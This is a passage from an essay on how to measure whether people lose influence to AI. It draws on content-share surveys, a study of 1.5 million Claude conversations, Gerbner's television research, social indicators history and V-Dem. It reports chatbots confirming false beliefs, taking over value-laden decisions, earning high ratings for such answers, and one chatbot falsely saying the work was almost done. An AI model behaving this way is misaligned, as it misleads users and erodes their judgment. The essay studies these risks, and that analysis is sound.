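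Other figures cover particular kinds of content. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 that detected AI use in about 9%, mostly in small local papers. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate, now very out of date, that AI wrote around 2.5% of a large sample of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024. The web surveys hardly cover social media feeds, video and television, which take up much of people's attention.

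The surveys also miss chatbots' answers, which don't appear on public web pages. About half of American adults use chatbots and 24% use them daily, according to Bestvater and colleagues. Because AI writes every answer and someone reads nearly all of them, these answers may be one of the largest categories of AI content that people consume. A better measure would sample what people see instead of what is on web pages. Television ratings companies have long paid households for permission to record what they watch, and researchers could similarly ask a panel of volunteers to share a sample of what appears on their screens.

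Even a good figure for consumption would mostly measure how much AI is used, rather than how much influence people have. The web estimates count a page as AI text whether a company generated it without reading it or an immigrant business owner wrote it and had AI fix the grammar. The business owner may well have gained influence, since more people will now read what they write.

### How common are relationships with AI?

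Estimates of AI companionship vary widely because researchers count different things. In a 2025 survey of about 1,000 American teenagers, the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that 72% had tried an AI companion at least once, and about half used one at least a few times a month. But trying a companion once is weak evidence of a relationship, and only about a third of the teenagers had used companions for social interaction or relationships.

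Anthropic measured something much narrower, emotional attachment to Claude. In a week of conversations in December 2025, about 1 in 1,200 showed severe attachment, such as treating Claude as a romantic partner, and about 1 in 150 showed milder attachment. An AI model rated the conversations, so the ratings contain errors.

A rate per conversation can't be converted into a rate per person without knowing who had the conversations. If a million people each have ten conversations a week, and 1 in 1,200 conversations shows severe attachment, about 8,300 conversations show it each week. Those might come from 8,300 people who each had one, or from 830 people whose ten conversations all showed it. Claude is also mainly a general assistant, and people who want an AI girlfriend can choose apps designed for that.

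How deeply people depend on AI companions is harder to measure than how many people use them. Researchers could ask whether people with AI companions see their friends less, or what happens when a companion disappears. In February 2023 the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay from the app, and some users described grief at losing the partner they knew. Their reaction showed how much they depended on the app, and that a company could change thousands of relationships with one software update.

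### Are people passing on culture differently?

The third proposed measure has no standard estimate, and the nearest evidence is about writing style. Bestvater and colleagues tracked features that AI models are known to overuse on pages published after ChatGPT's release. Between the first half of 2023 and 2026, em dashes became about twice as common, Oxford commas rose by 63%, and the use of words such as "delve" and "tapestry" more than doubled.

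AI may have written the pages where the features appear, so these changes don't show that people have picked up habits from AI. The features are also unreliable signs of AI writing, because the favored words became slightly less common between late 2025 and 2026 while the share of pages flagged as AI kept rising.

Speech is better evidence than writing. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development studied hundreds of thousands of academic talks and podcast episodes, and found that speakers used words typical of ChatGPT more often after its release. Some may have been reading scripts that AI had drafted, but this is less likely in a casual podcast conversation. The finding suggests that AI can change how people talk to each other, but it doesn't show that AI has changed anything more important than vocabulary.

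Culture can also pass from one AI model to the next without going through people. Visokay and colleagues point out that developers train models on text from the web, so earlier models increasingly influence the style and norms of later ones. To track how culture passes between people, researchers would need to ask people where they learned particular things, such as a recipe, a prayer or an opinion about a war, and repeat the survey over many years.

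### What 1.5 million conversations can show

Some researchers have looked directly at whether AI distorts people's judgment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors had also co-written the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment. They looked for three kinds of *disempowerment potential*:

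- *reality distortion*, where a conversation could lead someone to false beliefs, for example when the AI confirms that the government is stalking them;
- *value judgment distortion*, where someone hands moral judgments to the AI, such as whether their partner is a bad person;
- *action distortion*, where someone lets the AI make or carry out decisions that depend on their values, for example by sending a breakup message it wrote.

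A small AI model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind. Anthropic reports severe ratings in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Rates also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

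Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, and rare events need a stricter one. If the model wrongly rated just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe reality distortion, about two-thirds of the conversations with that rating would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

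The researchers measured the potential for harm because a transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or what they did afterwards. They compare this to a visit to a doctor, who has a lot of power over what patients believe about their own health. That power could do harm, but a good doctor uses it to give patients what they want. The researchers also found some signs of actual harm, such as users who regretted sending a message the AI had written. Signs that people had adopted false beliefs and acted on them appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted action in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice don't always come back to tell the chatbot.

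The study's most worrying result is that moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited period. The rise also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain it.

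The trend may still reflect who sends feedback and why. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 30 are worrying and 500 are complaints about tasks the AI got wrong. If a better model halves the complaints, users rate only 750 conversations, and the worrying share rises from 3% to 4% even though the number of worrying conversations hasn't changed. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their problems. The authors could not separate these explanations, and I don't think the trend should count as evidence that AI is disempowering more people until someone finds it in a representative sample.

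Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their own values, but they stayed high when someone seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. This makes sense, because people who believe something false don't know that it is false. A company could therefore make the problem worse by training its models to earn high ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It didn't favor disempowering answers much, but it didn't reliably give them lower scores either.

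### Why individual results don't add up to a society

Even perfect measurements of individual conversations would not show how much influence people have over society. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the distortions they study. Everyone might use AI wisely and still lose their jobs and political leverage, or many people might get terrible advice about their romantic relationships while their government still did what voters wanted.

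Adding up individual effects also requires knowing whether they point in the same direction. If AI persuades 5% of voters in a close election to vote against their own values, but equal numbers switch each way, the result stays the same. If it persuades only 1% but they all switch to the same candidate, it could decide the election. A severity rating for each conversation would make the first case look worse, and the second might contain only conversations with a mild rating or none.

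People outside an AI company would struggle to check for such a common nudge. Anthropic acknowledges that outside researchers mostly must choose between companies' own analyses and public datasets that may not represent ordinary use. In a pilot, the company let three outside institutions design their own studies of Claude data.

### People who feel more capable

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025. They collected video diaries and interviewed people for about two hours in their homes and offices. Four of the nine authors worked for Google, which funded the research.

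Participants most often reported that AI had made them more able to shape their own lives. This mattered more to them than whether the AI was reliable. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It kept saying the work was almost done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much in other ways, including in leaving a religious cult.

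These results are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the Claude study. A participant the researchers call Angela credited AI with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Beacock and colleagues recorded a gain in agency, but if Angela had asked Claude what to do and followed its instructions, the Claude study might have counted the conversations as potentially disempowering. Which description is right depends on things neither study could check, such as how the manager really behaved. People with unpredictable lives and little support reported the largest gains, perhaps because they had the most to gain or because they were the easiest to mislead.

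Participants rarely felt that AI gave them more power over the labor market, government or technology itself. One German actor described feeling powerless about AI's effect on society: "I can't stop it." The study was small and focused on people who already used chatbots every day, so it can't show how common this combination is. But it suggests that surveys should ask separately about power over one's own life and power over society, because a single question about feeling in control could hide a fall in people's sense of power over society.

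### Gerbner's attempt to connect content with belief

Earlier researchers faced a similar problem with television. In the late 1960s, the communications scholar George Gerbner began what became the Cultural Indicators project at the University of Pennsylvania. The project studied how media institutions decide what to make, recorded what television showed, and tested whether viewers came to see the world as television portrayed it.

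For the second part, trained coders watched about a week of network drama each year and recorded who appeared, what they did and who got hurt. Gerbner's team combined some of the results into a violence index:

violence index = %P + 2(R/P) + 2(R/H) + %V + %K

Here %P is the percentage of programs with any violence, R/P and R/H are the numbers of violent episodes per program and per hour, and %V and %K are the percentages of leading characters involved in violence and in killing. If 80% of programs were violent, with five violent episodes per program and eight per hour, and 60% of leading characters were involved in violence and 10% in killing, the index would be 80 + 10 + 16 + 60 + 10 = 176. There was no particular reason to double two of the terms. The network CBS also objected that the coders counted slapstick and accidents as violence.

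Gerbner then surveyed viewers, asking among other things whether a person's chance of being involved in violence in a given week was closer to 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. Heavy viewers were more likely to choose 1 in 10, which Gerbner called the "television answer" because it was closer to life on the screen. He called television's long-term effect on beliefs *cultivation*.

Critics doubted that television was making people fearful. In 1979, Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald found that people in high-crime parts of Toronto watched more television and were more afraid. The overall link between viewing and fear largely disappeared once they took neighbourhood into account. Paul Hirsch reanalysed the American survey data that Gerbner's team had used and found that the effect nearly vanished after controlling for several characteristics at once. People who never watched television were also more fearful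 than light viewers, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

Gerbner's team replied that television pulls different groups towards a common outlook, so it can raise fear in one group and lower it in another. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to disprove. Michael Morgan and James Shanahan's 1997 review of two decades of studies found an average correlation of about 0.09 between viewing and giving the television answer, so viewing accounted for less than 1% of the differences in people's answers.

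Gerbner had a good argument that such a small number might understate television's effect. Light viewers lived among heavy viewers and watched a fair amount themselves, so comparing the two groups would miss any effect television had on everyone. Comparisons between AI users and non-users will have the same problem once people who never use AI read, work with and argue with people who do. Researchers who want a baseline should therefore survey beliefs and habits now, and keep asking the same questions.

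Gerbner had an easier task in one respect. A few American networks supplied most of what people watched, so one week of programs was a reasonable sample of a shared culture. Chatbots and personalised feeds show each person something different, and coding that content would require data that mostly belongs to companies. The project's basic design is still better than counting AI-made pages, because it measured the content and the audience separately and then tested whether they were connected.

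### Who has to make a Canadian program?

Canada's broadcasting rules offer another precedent, for deciding who made something. To promote Canadian culture, the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, requires broadcasters to support Canadian programs, so it has to define them. Under its long-standing system, a drama earns points when Canadians hold the key creative positions, whether or not its themes are Canadian.

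| Position held by a Canadian | Points |
|---|---|
| Director | 2 |
| Screenwriter | 2 |
| Lead performer | 1 |
| Second lead performer | 1 |
| Production designer | 1 |
| Director of photography | 1 |
| Music composer | 1 |
| Picture editor | 1 |

A program normally qualifies as Canadian only if it has a Canadian producer, scores at least six of the ten points, and directs most of its spending to Canadians. *The Handmaid's Tale*, which an American studio filmed largely in Ontario from a novel by the Canadian writer Margaret Atwood, doesn't qualify.

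One could replace "Canadian" with "human" and score films the same way. If AI wrote and directed a film and people did everything else, it would get six points. If people wrote and directed it and AI did everything else, it would get four, even though people had chosen the story and how to tell it. The Canadian rules partly avoid this problem by also requiring a Canadian director or screenwriter.

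The CRTC revised its definition in November 2025, adding positions such as showrunner, the person in overall creative charge of a series. The new rules require humans to hold the key creative positions, so a producer can't earn points by giving one to an AI system. But the points depend on who holds the position, not on how much of the work that person does. A screenwriter who accepts an AI's script almost unchanged would earn as many points as one who spent a year writing it.

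Canada's radio rules have already had trouble with shared authorship. In 1991 most of the songs on a hit album by the Canadian singer Bryan Adams did not count as Canadian because he had written them with a foreign producer. After a public row, the CRTC changed the rules to give credit to Canadians who had written at least half of a song. With two songwriters, the credits and royalty agreements show how they divided the work. No such agreement exists with an AI system, so a regulator would have to look at the drafts and prompts to learn how much of a song a person wrote.

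## What did the social indicators movement try, and why did it lose momentum?

Canada's points system has one narrow purpose, and the regulator that runs it has power over broadcasters. In the 1960s, American social scientists began a much broader effort, the social indicators movement, to produce regular statistics on the condition of a whole society. They hoped governments would use these statistics as they used economic figures. The movement is probably the closest precedent for monitoring human influence. It produced a great deal of data but led to much less action than its founders expected.

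### Fifteen hundred pages without advice

Several of the movement's leaders had studied under William Ogburn, a sociologist at the University of Chicago. Ogburn directed research for President Herbert Hoover's committee on social trends, which published *Recent Social Trends* in 1933. The report had more than 1,500 pages on subjects such as population, health and education. Ogburn thought a social report should present data and leave out interpretation and policy advice. According to *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* (Cobb and Rixford, 1998), the resulting report gave readers little help in understanding or solving the problems of the Great Depression.

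Statisticians had reason to be cautious about interpretation, because they could lose their jobs for taking sides. The first directors of the Massachusetts Bureau of Statistics of Labor, founded in 1869, wanted to prove that employers paid workers less than their labor was worth. Business owners objected, and the governor replaced the directors. Their successor, Carroll Wright, promised neutral facts, though he also argued publicly that the facts would prevent labor agitation. But statisticians who avoided taking sides risked producing figures that nobody knew how to use.

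### From the moon landings to a social report

*What's special about happiness as a social indicator?* (Helliwell, 2018) traces the American movement to NASA's wish to measure the secondary benefits of landing on the moon. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences studied the space program's side effects on American society, but the researchers had too little data to detect any. Some of the researchers instead argued for better data in *Social Indicators*, a 1966 book edited by Raymond Bauer of Harvard.

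One contributor, Albert Biderman, took 81 goals that a presidential commission had set for the country in 1960 and looked for statistics on each in two standard government reference books. He found data for only 59% of the goals, according to *Social Indicators*, a review for Congress (Knezo 1973). The books covered every goal for education, health and economic growth, but had little on the democratic process or the status of the individual, the goals closest to human influence.

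Economists had shown what better statistics might achieve. They had advised the president through the Council of Economic Advisers since 1946, and the economy seemed to respond to the 1964 tax cut much as they had predicted. Other social scientists wanted similar influence. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson told the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare to develop social indicators. The department put the economist Mancur Olson in charge and formed a Panel on Social Indicators, chaired by the sociologist Daniel Bell and by William Gorham, a department official. One of its seven sub-panels dealt with participation in the organised life of society. Resources for the Future, a research organisation whose staff helped with the environmental work, warned at the time that participation might be hard to express in numbers.

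The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Toward a social report* (1969) appeared in the last days of Johnson's presidency. Its 101 pages covered health, social mobility, the environment, income, public safety, learning and the arts, and finally "participation and alienation". Olson's team tried to assess results rather than spending and activity. For example, according to Time's *Social Policy*, medicine had progressed dramatically over the previous decade, but the average American could expect to spend as much time in a sickbed or an institution as before.

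### Olson's definition of an indicator

Olson defined a social indicator as a "statistic of direct normative interest" that helps people make "concise, comprehensive and balanced judgments" about the condition of a society. "Normative" here means that if the figure moves in a particular direction and nothing else changes, people are better off. According to the encyclopedia article *Social Indicators*, this rules out the number of doctors or police officers but allows rates of illness or crime. The number of doctors can rise, for example, without people becoming healthier.

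The definition prevents effort from being counted as success, but it works only if people agree about what needs improving and what "better" means. Olson's team discussed the rising divorce rate, which religious leaders saw as a sign of decline. But the proportion of Americans who were married had also risen since 1940, largely because more people were remarrying. Whether a divorce leaves people better off also depends a good deal on the marriage.

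Other researchers thought the definition left out too much. The smoking rate, for example, isn't a direct measure of health, but it helps explain illness and can change long before the death rate does. Followers of Ogburn's approach therefore wanted indicators to describe how society was changing, whether or not the changes were clearly good or bad. In *Toward A Social Report*, a critical review for RAND, Taeuber (1970) concluded that the government's report was best seen as a case for "its own brand of social indicators".

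By Olson's standard, the share of decisions that AI systems make is more like the number of doctors than the rate of illness.

### Participation, alienation and the missing data

The 1969 report came closest to measuring influence in its chapter on participation and alienation. The chapter's title ended with the question "What Do We Need to Learn?", and almost everything still had to be learned. According to Time, researchers were still developing ways to measure powerlessness, freedom of expression and the obtuseness of bureaucrats.

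Some relevant data did exist. Since 1952, the University of Michigan's election surveys had asked Americans whether they agreed that people like them had no say in what the government did. About three in ten agreed in the early 1960s, and about four in ten by 1968. This large increase came during the Vietnam War and the urban riots. But the question only measures how much influence people think they have. The government might have been ignoring them just as much in 1960, when they trusted it more.

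Participation statistics have the opposite weakness, because they measure what people do but not what happens as a result. If residents filled a town hall every month to oppose a road that the council had already decided to build, attendance figures would show a very engaged town. Neither those figures nor surveys of alienation can show what the council would have done if everybody had stayed at home, which is the comparison Dahl's approach requires.

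### Mondale's council of social advisers

Senator Walter Mondale wanted to give social statistics a permanent place in government. His bill, first introduced in 1967, would have created a council of three social advisers to the president, modelled on the Council of Economic Advisers. It would also have required an annual presidential report on education, health, housing and other subjects, including alienation and political participation.

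In *Social Advisers, Social Accounting, and the Presidency*, Mondale argued that social scientists had understood conditions in places such as Watts and Detroit before the riots, but had published their findings in journals that decision-makers didn't read. He also recounted testimony by Joseph Califano, a former aide to Johnson, that in 1965 the government did not know who was receiving welfare and took almost two years to find out. Only about 50,000 of the 7.3 million recipients were men who might have been able to work, far fewer than many people believed.

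Mondale's best example was the Job Corps, a training program for poor young people. Government auditors reported that it cost $6,000 to $8,000 a year for each trainee and that 65% of participants succeeded. Six months of training therefore cost roughly $4,600 to $6,200 for each successful trainee. The Nixon administration made deep cuts without comparable figures for the alternatives, and about 17,000 trainees lost their places. One program the administration favored was later found to have a success rate of only 30% to 50%.

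Mondale was hardly neutral, and the two programs may have served people with different problems. Even so, a 65% success rate is hard to judge without knowing what else the money could have achieved. A figure for human influence would also need a comparison, such as an earlier year or a similar institution that uses less AI.

The Senate passed the bill on September 10, 1970, but the House didn't act on it. The Senate passed it again in the next Congress, but it never became law. Both the Johnson and Nixon administrations said they supported social reporting but opposed a new council. Some social scientists also opposed it. Eleanor Bernert Sheldon, who became president of the Social Science Research Council in 1972, thought researchers needed better data and more basic research before they advised governments.

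Mondale pointed out that presidents had come to value councils that Congress had forced on them. But he accepted that the council's annual report would not contradict the president's views. That would be a serious problem for a report on human influence, because the president would be reporting on how far the public could constrain the president.

### A book that few officials used

The government published three large volumes of social statistics, in 1974, 1977 and 1981. They contained hundreds of charts, but under political pressure their compilers left out interpretation. In July 1975, the researchers Caplan and Barton surveyed 270 senior federal executives about the first volume. Only 22% knew of it, no more than 4% had used it in their work, and nobody said it had played an important role in a policy decision.

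More than a third of the same executives described using social statistics from other sources to make or shape policy. The executives ignored the new book partly because they could already get the same data, often in a more recent form, from the agencies that collected it. They also complained that the book lacked interpretation and information on people's attitudes.

The government stopped the series after the third volume. The Social Science Research Council's centre for social indicators, which opened in Washington in 1972, closed when its funding ended.

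### Why did it lose momentum?

By 1989 the social indicators movement's decline was clear enough for the *Journal of Public Policy* to invite its pioneers from Europe and America to a symposium called *Whatever Happened to Social Indicators?* Drawing partly on the symposium's contributors, Cobb and Rixford list seven explanations for the decline. Four seem most relevant to monitoring human influence.

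In *Global Change and Indicators of Social Development*, Estes (2005) blames a succession of conservative governments for bringing the American movement almost to a halt. Budget deficits in the early 1980s also gave governments a reason to cut spending. These two factors explain the timing of the closures fairly well, but not why so few officials were using the flagship publication in 1975, or why the administration of Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, kept publishing charts without interpretation.

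One reason the movement lost momentum was its weak theory. Bauer told Time that social scientists had no model of society as precise as economists' model of the economy. When unemployment rises, an economist can use a theory, though perhaps a wrong one, to suggest cutting interest rates, but there is no equivalent for someone who sees alienation rise. Cobb and Rixford consider this the central failure and think indicator projects should test explanations instead of collecting trends. In Honolulu, for example, residents compared figures to see whether more tourism would bring more jobs. They were surprised to find that it didn't necessarily do so, and concluded that the way to create jobs was to diversify the economy.

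But a good explanation isn't always necessary or sufficient for action. Cobb and Rixford observe that Congress passed water pollution laws largely because of photographs of dead fish, before there were good measurements of water quality. Governments did little about smoking for many years after researchers linked it to disease.

Social indicators have no common unit. Economists can add haircuts and tractors together because both have prices, but there is no agreed way to add an extra year of life expectancy to a five-point fall in voter turnout. This made a social equivalent of GDP difficult to build. It seems a poor explanation for the movement's decline, though, because central banks find inflation and unemployment figures very useful without adding them together.

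**The social indicators volumes had no specific user with the power to act on them.** The Council of Economic Advisers' monthly figures go to Congress, the Federal Reserve and business leaders, who can all act on them, but the social indicators volumes went to a general audience. Cobb and Rixford contrast this with Santa Monica, California, where the city government found that only 15% of its own vehicles used cleaner fuels. Because it owned the vehicles, it could act on the figure directly, and it set a target of 75%.

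This last explanation fits the 1975 survey best. Officials used statistics relevant to their decisions and ignored a general survey of society. It also helps explain why social reporting lasted longer in Europe. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands had large welfare states, and their governments expected to intervene in the conditions the reports described. Weak theory probably made the problem worse, since officials who don't know what causes a trend can't tell whether it is their responsibility.

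### What survived

Parts of the movement outlasted its decline. It had spread to European countries and international organisations (Noll, 2004). The OECD began a program in 1970, and the United Nations commissioned the economist Richard Stone to design a system of social and demographic statistics. The OECD's program stalled after 1986, but the organisation has again published social indicators regularly since 2001. National social reports continued in several countries long after the American volumes ended.

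Much of the lasting work was in surveys. The General Social Survey, which began in 1972, still collects data on Americans' attitudes and habits, and the government still surveys households about crimes they have suffered. Research on life satisfaction was a small part of the early movement but became one of its most successful branches. In 2011 the UN General Assembly invited countries to measure their people's happiness. These statistics are valuable, but they measure welfare rather than influence.

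A Swedish survey from 1968 came closer to measuring influence. Its designers asked what resources people had to direct their own lives, and rejected a single score for welfare. These resources included political ones, such as belonging to a union or party and being able to write an appeal against an official decision. A person who knows how to appeal may still lose every time, so these questions measure what Dahl called the base of power, not its effects. But they are specific and easy to ask, and the survey has included them for decades.

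### When a measure becomes a target

The movement's founders worried mostly that governments would ignore their statistics. In the mid-1970s, however, the psychologist Donald Campbell warned, in what is known as *Campbell's law*, that the more heavily people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor.

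David Seidman and Michael Couzens documented an example in Washington, D.C. President Richard Nixon had promised to reduce crime there, and in 1969 a new police chief threatened to replace commanders who failed to do so. The FBI's national crime index then included only thefts of at least $50. Seidman and Couzens found that the police began valuing more stolen goods at just under $50. Marking down 60 out of 600 eligible thefts in this way would cut the recorded total by 10%, even if thieves stole just as much.

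Surveys of victims offer a check on police crime figures because the police don't control the answers. The surveys have errors too, since people forget crimes or don't want to discuss them. But someone who wanted to corrupt both sources would have to influence thousands of households as well as the police.

The economist Charles Goodhart described a related problem in 1975, when writing about the money supply. *Goodhart's law* holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down when a government tries to use it for control. This can happen even if nobody falsifies the data. Suppose labor's share of income is a good sign of how much employers need people, and a government keeps it at 60% by subsidising jobs that machines could do. Statisticians would still measure the share correctly, but it would no longer indicate how much employers needed people.

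Several of the proposed AI indicators would be easy to distort if anything important depended on them.

| Indicator | How someone could improve the figure without giving people more influence |
|---|---|
| Share of decisions made by AI | Have an employee sign every AI recommendation |
| Rate at which people override AI | Set staff a quota and let them meet it with trivial changes |
| AI's share of a company's own research | Reclassify work that AI leads as collaboration |
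| AI's share of web text | Rewrite AI text until detectors miss it |
| Labor's share of income | Pay people for work that nobody needs |
| Share of government revenue from ordinary taxes | Pay households a basic income and tax it back |

The first three are the most exposed, because the same organisation makes the decisions, supplies the figures and suffers the consequences of a bad result. To impress investors, a company may also exaggerate how much of its research AI does, then find reasons to report less if a regulator sets a limit.

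Labor's share of income is harder to manipulate. Moving the American figure by one percentage point would take hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and no company could do it alone. But people can still distort the figure without meaning to. Matthew Smith and colleagues estimate that about a third of the fall in the labor share of US corporations between 1978 and 2017 came from owner-managers who reported their pay as profit, mostly for tax reasons.

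### What a monitor of human influence would need

A program to monitor human influence would need to identify who will use each figure. Data on how long officials spend reviewing an AI system's recommendations could go to a body with the power to suspend the system. That body should say in advance what result would make it act. National trends such as labor's share of income are harder to assign, because no single body controls them, but a legislature might still commit to holding hearings if a figure crosses a chosen threshold.

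Whoever publishes the figures would also have to say which direction is worse and why. If the override rate fell, they would have to publish it with the results of tests that use planted errors. That judgment is political as well as technical, and some readers will object, as business owners did in Massachusetts. Publishing the reasoning, and not only the charts, lets those readers argue with it.

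The list would have to be short. Oregon started its public benchmarks with 158 indicators, let them grow to 272, and then cut them to 92 to make the set more useful. A monitor of human influence might do better with five or six, each backed by a second source that the monitored organisation doesn't control. For example, an audit could compare a company's records of who made its decisions with anonymous interviews of its staff.

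The monitor would need protection from the government as well. A government that depends less on its citizens has less reason to publish evidence of that change, and could end an official series as easily as the US government ended its social indicators volumes. Legal protection for the statistical office would help, but a hostile government can change the law. Having universities or international bodies collect some of the data would be safer, ideally with funding from more than one country.

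Finally, the definitions have to come before the data. The 1930 US census sorted people into seven employment categories without a settled definition of unemployment. Some categories contained both employed and unemployed people, so the census could not provide the baseline that officials wanted as the Depression deepened. If researchers in the 2030s are to know whether people have lost influence to AI, people have to agree on what to count and take the first measurements while humans still do most of the work.

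## How do democratic audits measure popular control?

A democratic audit is a structured assessment of how far a country's people control public decisions, and how equally they share that control. The political scientists who conduct these audits settled their definitions before they collected data. The method comes from Britain, where the political theorist David Beetham developed its principles in the 1990s for a research project called the Democratic Audit. In *Political Power and Democratic Control in Britain* (1999), Beetham and Stuart Weir, the project's director, found that governments had a great deal of power and that Parliament was poorly equipped to hold them to account.

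International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, later adapted the method for use in any country. Its *Democracy Assessment* (2008) describes one of the worries behind the method, which was that many people felt decisions important to their lives had passed from elected governments to international organisations, transnational companies and global markets. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar worry about AI.

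### From two principles to ninety questions

*Assessing the Quality of Democracy* (Beetham, Carvalho and colleagues, 2008), a guide to the method, calls a decision democratic to the extent that all members of a group, considered as equals, have a controlling influence over it. This definition contains two principles, popular control and political equality. If a few landowning families controlled a government completely, some people would have control, but there would be no equality. Elections that changed nothing would give people no control, even if everyone had an equal vote.

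These principles are too general to check directly, so the guide breaks them into seven values, such as participation, transparency, accountability and responsiveness. People often confuse the last two. Accountability comes after a decision, as when a minister has to explain a failed project and may lose the job over it, while responsiveness comes before, as when a government consults the people a new law would affect.

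*Assessing the Quality of Democracy* (Landman, Beetham and colleagues, 2008), a shorter overview with the same title, lists the 90 questions that follow from these values, 15 broad and 75 specific. Only people who live in a country may assess it, on the grounds that outsiders don't know its history and culture well enough. By 2008, teams in at least 20 countries had used the framework, including Mongolia, Kenya and the Netherlands.

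### One question from start to finish

One of the 75 specific questions is whether parliament is independent of the executive (the ministers and officials who run the government) and whether its members can speak freely. This matters for popular control because voters can't monitor ministers constantly. They elect members of parliament to do it for them, and members can't do it properly if ministers control them.

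The guide suggests three kinds of evidence. Assessors first read the laws to see whether parliament controls its own staff, budget, timetable and legal advice, and whether it can recall itself from recess. They then check whether these rights hold in practice. Finally, they look for bad signs, such as a parliament that relies on the executive for something essential to its work.

In Britain, for example, members of the House of Commons have had legal protection since 1689 for what they say in debates, and a commission chaired by the Speaker oversees the House's budget. But the House's rules give the government's business priority on most days, and during a recess only ministers can ask the Speaker to recall the House.

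Assessors choose the standard by which they judge these facts. The guide lists several, including the Commonwealth's Latimer House Guidelines of 1998, which reaffirm the protection of 1689, so Britain does well by them. On recalling Parliament, a team might compare Britain with Germany, where a third of the members of the Bundestag can force it to meet, and Britain would do badly. Because the choice of standard can largely determine the result, a team ought to publish its reasons for that choice.

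The last step is a judgment. Latvia's assessors rated each question on a five-step scale from "very good" to "very poor". For each group of questions, they also named the best feature, the most serious problem and a possible improvement. An assessor using that scale might reasonably rate the Commons "good" for free speech and "poor" for control of its timetable, and suggest letting members recall the House. In Mongolia, five national experts gave scores from 1 to 5. A national workshop then discusses the findings, where people can disagree with them.

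The main strength of this method is that readers can follow the reasoning and dispute any step. The ratings are hard to compare, though, because "poor" in Latvia may not mean the same as "poor" in Mongolia, and a new team ten years later may use the scale differently. International IDEA now also publishes numerical data for comparing countries. Its *Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) describes 30 separate indices based on the same two principles, with no overall score.

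### How V-Dem turns opinions into numbers

The largest project of this kind is V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), at the University of Gothenburg. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) report in *Democracy Report 2026* that over 4,200 scholars and other experts have helped it measure more than 600 attributes of democracy in 202 countries and territories, with data going back to 1789.

V-Dem's experts mostly rate narrow topics, such as the harassment of journalists, by choosing among a few written categories. They don't all apply the categories the same way. Suppose press freedom in some country stands at 1.2 on a hidden scale. One expert gives a 3 to anything above 1.0. A stricter expert gives a 3 only above 1.5, and so gives this country a 2. Their ratings differ even though they agree about how free the country's press is.

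V-Dem's statistical model estimates each expert's cut-off points by comparing the ratings of different experts, then uses those points to estimate the hidden value. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues explain in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that the model also gives less weight to experts whose ratings tend to move in the opposite direction from everyone else's. When the experts disagree more, V-Dem usually publishes a wider uncertainty range around its estimate.

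V-Dem then combines the estimates into its Electoral Democracy Index, which has five components: the right to vote, elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Half of the index comes from adding the components and half from multiplying them. If a country scored 0.9 on four components and zero on clean elections, the multiplied half would be zero, so free speech could only partly make up for sham elections. Anyone who combined indicators of human influence would also have to decide whether to add them, multiply them or do both. Adding them implies that influence over culture can make up for lost influence over the state.

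The 2026 report mostly uses a broader index of liberal democracy, which also covers civil liberties and the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive. The world average has fallen, but the size of the fall depends on how much weight each country gets.

| How countries count | World level of liberal democracy in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Equally | Back to 1995; 10% below the 2012 peak |
| By population | Back to 1978; 30% below the 2003 peak |
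| By territory | Back to 1989 |
| By size of economy | Lowest in over 50 years; more than 36% below the 2000 peak |

Nord and colleagues count 44 countries becoming less democratic and 18 becoming more democratic. About 74% of people live in autocracies. The United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Its score for the legislature's checks on the president fell by a third in 2025, while its scores for elections remained stable.

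### Have the experts become gloomier?

V-Dem's model can correct for one strict expert but not for experts who all become stricter together. In that case,

change in average score = real change + change in the experts' shared bias

and nobody can separate the two from the scores alone. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), argue that this may have happened. News coverage of threats to democracy has increased, and experts who read it may judge the same behavior more harshly than they used to.

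Little and Meng therefore looked for facts that require little judgment. If leaders around the world were undermining democracy, they should be losing fewer elections. But ruling parties have lost at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders facing term limits tried to evade them in 60 of 234 cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. Governments jailed more journalists, but fewer journalists were murdered. Little and Meng accepted that democracy had declined in some countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, but doubted that it had declined much worldwide.

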